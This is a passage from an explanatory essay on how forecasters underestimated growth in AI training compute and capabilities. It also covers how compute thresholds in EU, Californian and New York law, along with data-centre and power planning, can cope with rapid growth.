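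The experts' better result is weak evidence that expertise helped. Only 14 to 21 of them answered the questions that Hadshar compared with Cotra's forecasts, and just five or six specialised in AI. The others worked on subjects such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change.

The longer-range forecasts were much lower than the historical trend. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending on the largest run will double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, rising from $35 million to about $300 million. If Grok 4 cost $500 million, spending had already passed the 2050 figure in 2025. Cotra expected spending to double every 2.5 years from 2025.

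Teams with lower forecasts usually started with the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier, while those with higher forecasts asked how much a large company or a government could afford. One team wrote that costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas the 2018 trend would have required a run costing $0.2 to $1.5 billion in 2021, the range that Lyzhov gave. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suspected that the recent spending had been "researchers showing off".

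DeepMind had recently shown, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team concluded from this that the supply of text would hold models back and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed. Its training run cost about four times the $10 million at which costs were supposedly stuck.

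The forecasters were therefore partly working from an outdated starting value. Cotra had pointed out in her report that months pass between the end of a large training run and its publication. When spending grows 2.4x a year, a forecast that starts from a year-old figure will be too low by more than half, even if everything else in it is right.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

The same tournament's forecasts of AI capabilities were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants gave to events that later happened.

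| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%. The outcomes are related, because a general improvement in language models makes all of them more likely, so they are better evidence of one large misjudgement about AI than of four separate ones.

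A forecast of capabilities can be wrong even when the forecast of compute is right, because test scores also depend on algorithms and data. Someone could have predicted the size of GPT-4 exactly without knowing how well it would do at mathematics.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post assessing Cotra's report, finds that she was close on spending and the price of compute but underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 200%. She also made a smaller error by ignoring longer training runs. As a result, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, when it grew 10.7x. Over five years, growth at her rate would be 600-fold, compared with 140,000-fold at the actual rate.

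This had a large effect on her main conclusion, a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, which shared the low estimate of algorithmic progress, gave a median of 2043 for AGI. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the result was about 2030. That date is only a model's output, and it depends on how much compute such an AI would need, which nobody knows.

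Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. Her main source covered six image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, a halving every two to three and a half years, because she expected a narrow task like this to improve faster than AI in general. This adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is faster on hard ones, where more improvements are left to find.

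The tournament's superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, with required compute halving every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition. Epoch AI's estimate, published in December 2022, was a halving every nine months. So the superforecasters underestimated both spending and algorithmic progress. Cotra forecast spending more accurately than they did but underestimated algorithmic progress by more.

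### Bad compounding and short series

The participants in the laboratory experiments knew the growth rate, or could infer it from the numbers they saw, and still gave answers that were too low. Professional forecasters can calculate 2.4^5 with a spreadsheet, but they have to decide whether 2.4 is the right growth factor.

A rough calculation can separate the two errors in the tournament's forecast for 2024. Suppose a forecaster in October 2022 believed that the largest run cost $10 million and that costs would grow 2.4x a year. Correct compounding gives $67 million by the end of 2024. Someone who compounds only partially, like the median American in Levy and Tasoff's study, would arrive at $48 million. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. Over such a short period, even substantial bias would explain only part of the shortfall. The written arguments show that many forecasters also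 did not expect costs to keep growing at the old rate.

We can't tell from a low forecast for 2050 whether the forecaster compounded badly or believed growth would hit limits, and the same is true of low answers in the laboratory. Growth of 2.4x a year until then would multiply spending by a factor of tens of billions, which is impossible, so every sensible forecaster has to assume a slowdown. Starting with current costs and applying a modest multiplier does resemble the anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman found. But some forecasters also gave explicit reasons for expecting slow growth, and several of those reasons were sensible in 2022.

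Short data series also explain some of the forecasting errors. OpenAI's trend covered 15 systems over about five years and ended with an outlier. The apparent stall that followed lasted three or four years, and forecasters who trusted it expected too little growth. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied on six models. These errors could all occur without bad arithmetic, and compounding OpenAI's trend carefully made the resulting error larger.

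Forecasters do not underestimate every technology, either. In the same tournament, experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. If forecasters were generally unable to imagine rapid growth, these forecasts would have been too low.

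Individual participants in the tournament also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which simple rules work well. Its result covers 38 questions on several subjects, so it doesn't mean that extending a trend is always best for training compute. Extending the trend in OpenAI's data in 2018 would have produced a very inaccurate forecast.

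## Planning for a quantity that doubles every few months

Forecasts of training compute have sometimes been wrong by a factor of ten or more, but some decisions have to rely on them anyway. Governments take years to write laws, and companies take years to build data centres. Over a four-year project, the largest training run will become 81 times larger if compute grows 3x a year, 256 times larger at 4x and 625 times larger at 5x. All three rates are plausible, so planners have to prepare for outcomes that differ by a factor of nearly eight.

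### Dates are easier to forecast than levels

At a growth factor of g a year, the number of years it takes compute to grow K-fold is

t = ln K / ln g.

| Growth a year | Increase after 4 years | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 81x | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 4x | 256x | 20 months | 5.0 years |
| 5x | 625x | 17 months | 4.3 years |

Forecasts of training compute that assume growth of 4x and 5x a year differ by a factor of 2.4 after four years, and the gap keeps widening. But the time to reach any given level is 16% longer at 4x than at 5x. Dates are also easier for people to judge than levels, as the Swiss students showed when they estimated the growth of an outbreak.

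Planners can therefore decide what to do when the largest training run reaches a certain size, and give a range of dates for that. They can also work out when to start preparing. Suppose a government wants a testing laboratory ready for the first model trained with 10^28 FLOP, and the laboratory takes two years to set up. Compute grows 16-fold to 25-fold in two years, so work should begin when the largest run reaches 4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a range Grok 4 had already reached in July 2025.

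The range of dates has to be wide because the record for training compute rises in jumps. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would have reached 10^26 FLOP in March or April 2024, but the first known model above that level, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Grok 3 was about as large as the trend implied for its release date, but the forecast date for 10^26 FLOP was ten months too early because nobody had released a model just above that level.

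Forecast dates are much less certain if growth might slow. Starting from Grok 4, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029 if compute grows 5x a year, in late 2029 at 4x, and in early 2032 at 2.5x. If money or electricity runs out first, training runs may never reach that size, so a plan also needs to make sense in that case.

Preparing for rapid progress can make sense even when it is uncertain. OpenAI argued in 2018 that a reasonable chance of such progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse immediately. This argument is strongest for preparations that require few resources or would be useful however fast progress turns out to be.

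### The thresholds in European and American law

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act places more duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of July 2026), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks.

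The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Large training runs take a lot of planning, so the developer normally knows in advance how much compute it will use. The developer can contest the classification, but only with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

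The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A few days before these powers took effect, the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its other requirements. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

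In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses it, and so does New York's RAISE Act. The final version of the RAISE Act became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* leaves open whether federal policy will change what the states can enforce. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used compute thresholds for federal reporting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

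The California and EU laws count more compute than most of the estimates on charts do. California includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Epoch AI's main figure for a model leaves out fine-tuning, so a model whose listed compute is below a legal threshold could still exceed it under the law's method of counting.

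### How many models are above the thresholds

The American threshold is ten times the European one. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4x to 5x a year, it should grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months. Going from the European threshold to the American one actually took 23 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025.

After the leading developer passes a compute threshold, others follow. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that probably passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that Epoch AI believes are below it but can't rule out. The list seems to end in mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. Besides the largest American developers, the list includes models from Mistral in France, several Chinese companies and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

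Many of these models are so close to the threshold that their classification depends on the method used to estimate their compute. Nine have estimates below 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developers of one of them, Inflection-2.5, said it used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which works out to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead, because the model outperformed an earlier one that had used that much. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

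The American threshold has the same problem. Epoch AI has published estimates above 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the 2.1 × 10^26 in Epoch AI's main table. Developers know their own totals, so regulators who can demand them can tell much more reliably than outsiders whether a model exceeds the threshold.

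The number of models above a compute threshold can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* counts 11 models above 10^23 FLOP, a lower threshold than the American one, in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above the American threshold up to 2030. It first projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and running time. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one roughly as they were from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

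| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | New models in 2030 with at least 10% of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, where spending stops growing after companies finish the clusters already under construction, 61 models pass the threshold. Slower growth at the frontier only delays the crossings, because the largest models already exceed 10^26 FLOP. In the median scenario, more than 100 models would exceed even 10^27 FLOP by 2030.

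The projections probably understate how many models regulators would have to deal with. They cover only notable models, and the total can be at least four times higher for models far below the frontier. They also count a base model and its later versions as one model, while a law could count DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, as two. But the same company may develop many of the models, and checking a developer's fifth model should take less work than checking its first.

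### Alternatives to a fixed number

The simplest response is to raise the threshold. To stay at the same distance from the frontier, it would have to rise tenfold every 17 to 20 months, which is too fast for most legislatures. An agency can act more quickly. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. According to a California State Assembly analysis, proposed amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

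The main objection to raising the threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when someone trains a larger one. *California SB 53* (2025), which became law, acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. Better algorithms are even a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, developers can match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^25 about 25 months later. So a threshold meant to oversee every model above a certain level of capability should fall by a factor of about three each year, while one meant to oversee only the newest and least understood models should rise four- to fivefold.

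A relative threshold would cover, for example, every model trained with at least 10% as much compute as the largest one. Researchers already use moving thresholds: Pilz and colleagues included only machines with at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. A relative rule would keep the regulator's workload fairly stable, because the typical year since 2010 has had only about three notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run.

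But a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors were using, and they often keep that secret. The rule would also remove models from oversight for reasons unrelated to their risks. GPT-4 used only 6% as much compute as Grok 3, so a 10% rule would have stopped covering it in February 2025. Capabilities also spread quickly to other developers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best openly available model matched the cyber capabilities that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A rule that exempts models trailing the leaders would miss these models even though their capabilities were new only months before.

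Regulators could instead test what models can do, which targets the risks more directly. In the EU, the Commission can already classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can calculate its training compute in advance. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover later. It works better to use compute to choose which models to examine first, then use test results to decide what to do about them.

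Spending is another possible measure. New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The final version applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Revenue is easier to verify than the cost of a training run, which depends on whether one counts the price of buying the chips or only of using them. But a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it has much revenue. California has the same revenue test, and the California State Assembly describes a less demanding transparency report for frontier developers with less revenue.

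Replacing the 10^26-operation threshold with a revenue threshold would therefore create a serious gap. Using both, as California and New York do, mainly protects small developers from the heaviest duties while keeping some oversight of their models. The number of large companies' models above the compute threshold will still keep growing.

### Data centres and electricity

A company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. Training compute grows 29-fold in that time at 5x a year. But the building and its power supply don't have to grow as much, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and developers can train for longer.

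Someone planning a power supply should use the growth rate of power instead. The power needed by the leading AI supercomputers has doubled about every year, and the trend has held up well so far. Doubling every year from the 300 MW that Colossus needed in March 2025 gives about 950 MW for November 2026, when the largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt.

Suppose a grid connection takes four years, and the utility plans for demand to double every year. It would then expand capacity to 16 times the current level. Pilz and colleagues' interval for the growth rate runs from 1.6x to 2.2x a year. At 1.6x, the leading site would need only 6.6 times the current capacity, and nearly 60% of the total would go unused. At 2.2x, it would need 23 times the current capacity, and the utility could supply only about two thirds of that.

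If a utility builds too little capacity, expensive chips sit without power or developers have to spread training runs across several sites. Building too much can leave the utility's other customers paying for lines and power stations that nobody needs. Contracts that make the data centre's owner pay for the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it, would put more of this risk on the company that made the forecast.

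Chips lose value faster than buildings or power lines. Since 2023, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year. At that rate, a company that buys chips and leaves them idle for two years could have waited and bought the same computing power for less than half the price. If demand is uncertain, it makes sense to secure land and electricity early and order the chips as late as possible. Ordering late is risky when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026.

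Forecasts for the whole industry are even harder to plan around. AI data centres had a capacity of about 11 GW worldwide in 2024, and Epoch AI cites forecasts for 2030 that range from 45 to 327 GW. Turning these levels into dates helps less than usual, because the forecasts imply such different growth rates. If growth were steady, capacity would reach 45 GW about three and a half years earlier under the highest forecast than under the lowest. AI was already using tens of gigawatts by July 2026, so the lowest forecast now looks unlikely.

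Totals like these still help find mistakes. When Epoch AI added up the electricity needed for all the models in its projections to 2030, the first version of its median scenario required an unreasonable amount. Epoch AI then cut the cost of that scenario's largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The final version needs about 50 GW for training in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI to use.

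Long construction times also make the near future easier to predict. A very large site due to open within two years is probably under construction already, and Epoch AI tracks such projects through satellite images and building permits. In November 2026, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.5x in 14 months, whereas a rate of 5x a year would give 6.5x.

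A planner can use these figures to check a forecast date. If the trend continues from Grok 4, the first run of 10^28 FLOP would finish between May and September 2027. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 195 days on all of Colossus 2 or 79 days on Hyperion at its planned size. Those dates are possible only if a developer devotes the largest site in the world to one model for more than six months or trains across several sites. If it waits for Hyperion to reach full size, the run will finish in spring 2028 at the earliest. A reasonable range is therefore mid-2027 to the end of 2028.

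### What more compute buys

Most planners care about what AI systems can do, and compute growth can give a misleading impression of that. Larger training runs have improved language models so consistently that researchers call the pattern "scaling laws". In its simplest form, the relationship is

error = A × C^(−a),

where C is training compute, A and a are constants, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a text. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−a). With a = 0.05, roughly the value that OpenAI researchers found for language models in 2020, this factor is 0.89. Ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error, and a thousand times removes 29%. (More detailed versions of the formula add an amount of error that no increase in compute can remove.)

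If compute grows 5x a year, the error falls by about 8% a year, so exponential growth in compute produces steady rather than accelerating improvement. For that percentage to rise from year to year through scale alone, compute would have to grow faster than exponentially.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has also risen steadily. The best score has increased by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

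Training compute doesn't fully explain this rate. Among models that don't use reasoning methods, the best score has risen by only 6 points a year. The difference comes from a change in how developers train and run their models, not from faster growth in the size of training runs. A planner who watched only compute would have missed this change, and would probably have expected too much from GPT-4.5, a very large model whose release in February 2025 was widely seen as disappointing, according to Transformer.

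The line is also straight partly because of the units. If Epoch AI reported a score that doubled with every 14 points on its current index, the same models' scores would grow exponentially, doubling every year. Neither scale measures how much useful work a model can do.

### When steady progress has sudden effects

Gradual improvement can make AI useful for a task quite suddenly. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and the chance of a mistake at each step halves every year.

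| Year | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 2 | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 78% |

The error rate falls by the same proportion every year, yet the system goes from almost useless to fairly reliable in three years. A company that needs it to succeed more than half the time would see no benefit in year 2 and could start using it in year 3. The example is simplified, because real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and some steps may be much harder than others.

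This may have happened in mathematics in 2026. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. At its usual pace, the capabilities index would have risen by only about five points in those four months. Some of the increase in acknowledgments may come from changing habits, since mathematicians are more likely to acknowledge AI when they see colleagues do so. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

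But a high score doesn't guarantee that a model has crossed such a threshold, as Epoch AI found when it tried the leading models on its own work. Effects on society can also lag behind capabilities. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident, although AI models had become much better at hacking.

Planners can tie their decisions to a level of capability, just as they can to an amount of compute, by estimating when models will reach it and preparing for that point. If the best score on the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it should reach 180 around September 2027. Nobody knows which jobs a model with that score could do, and that is a harder problem than estimating the date.
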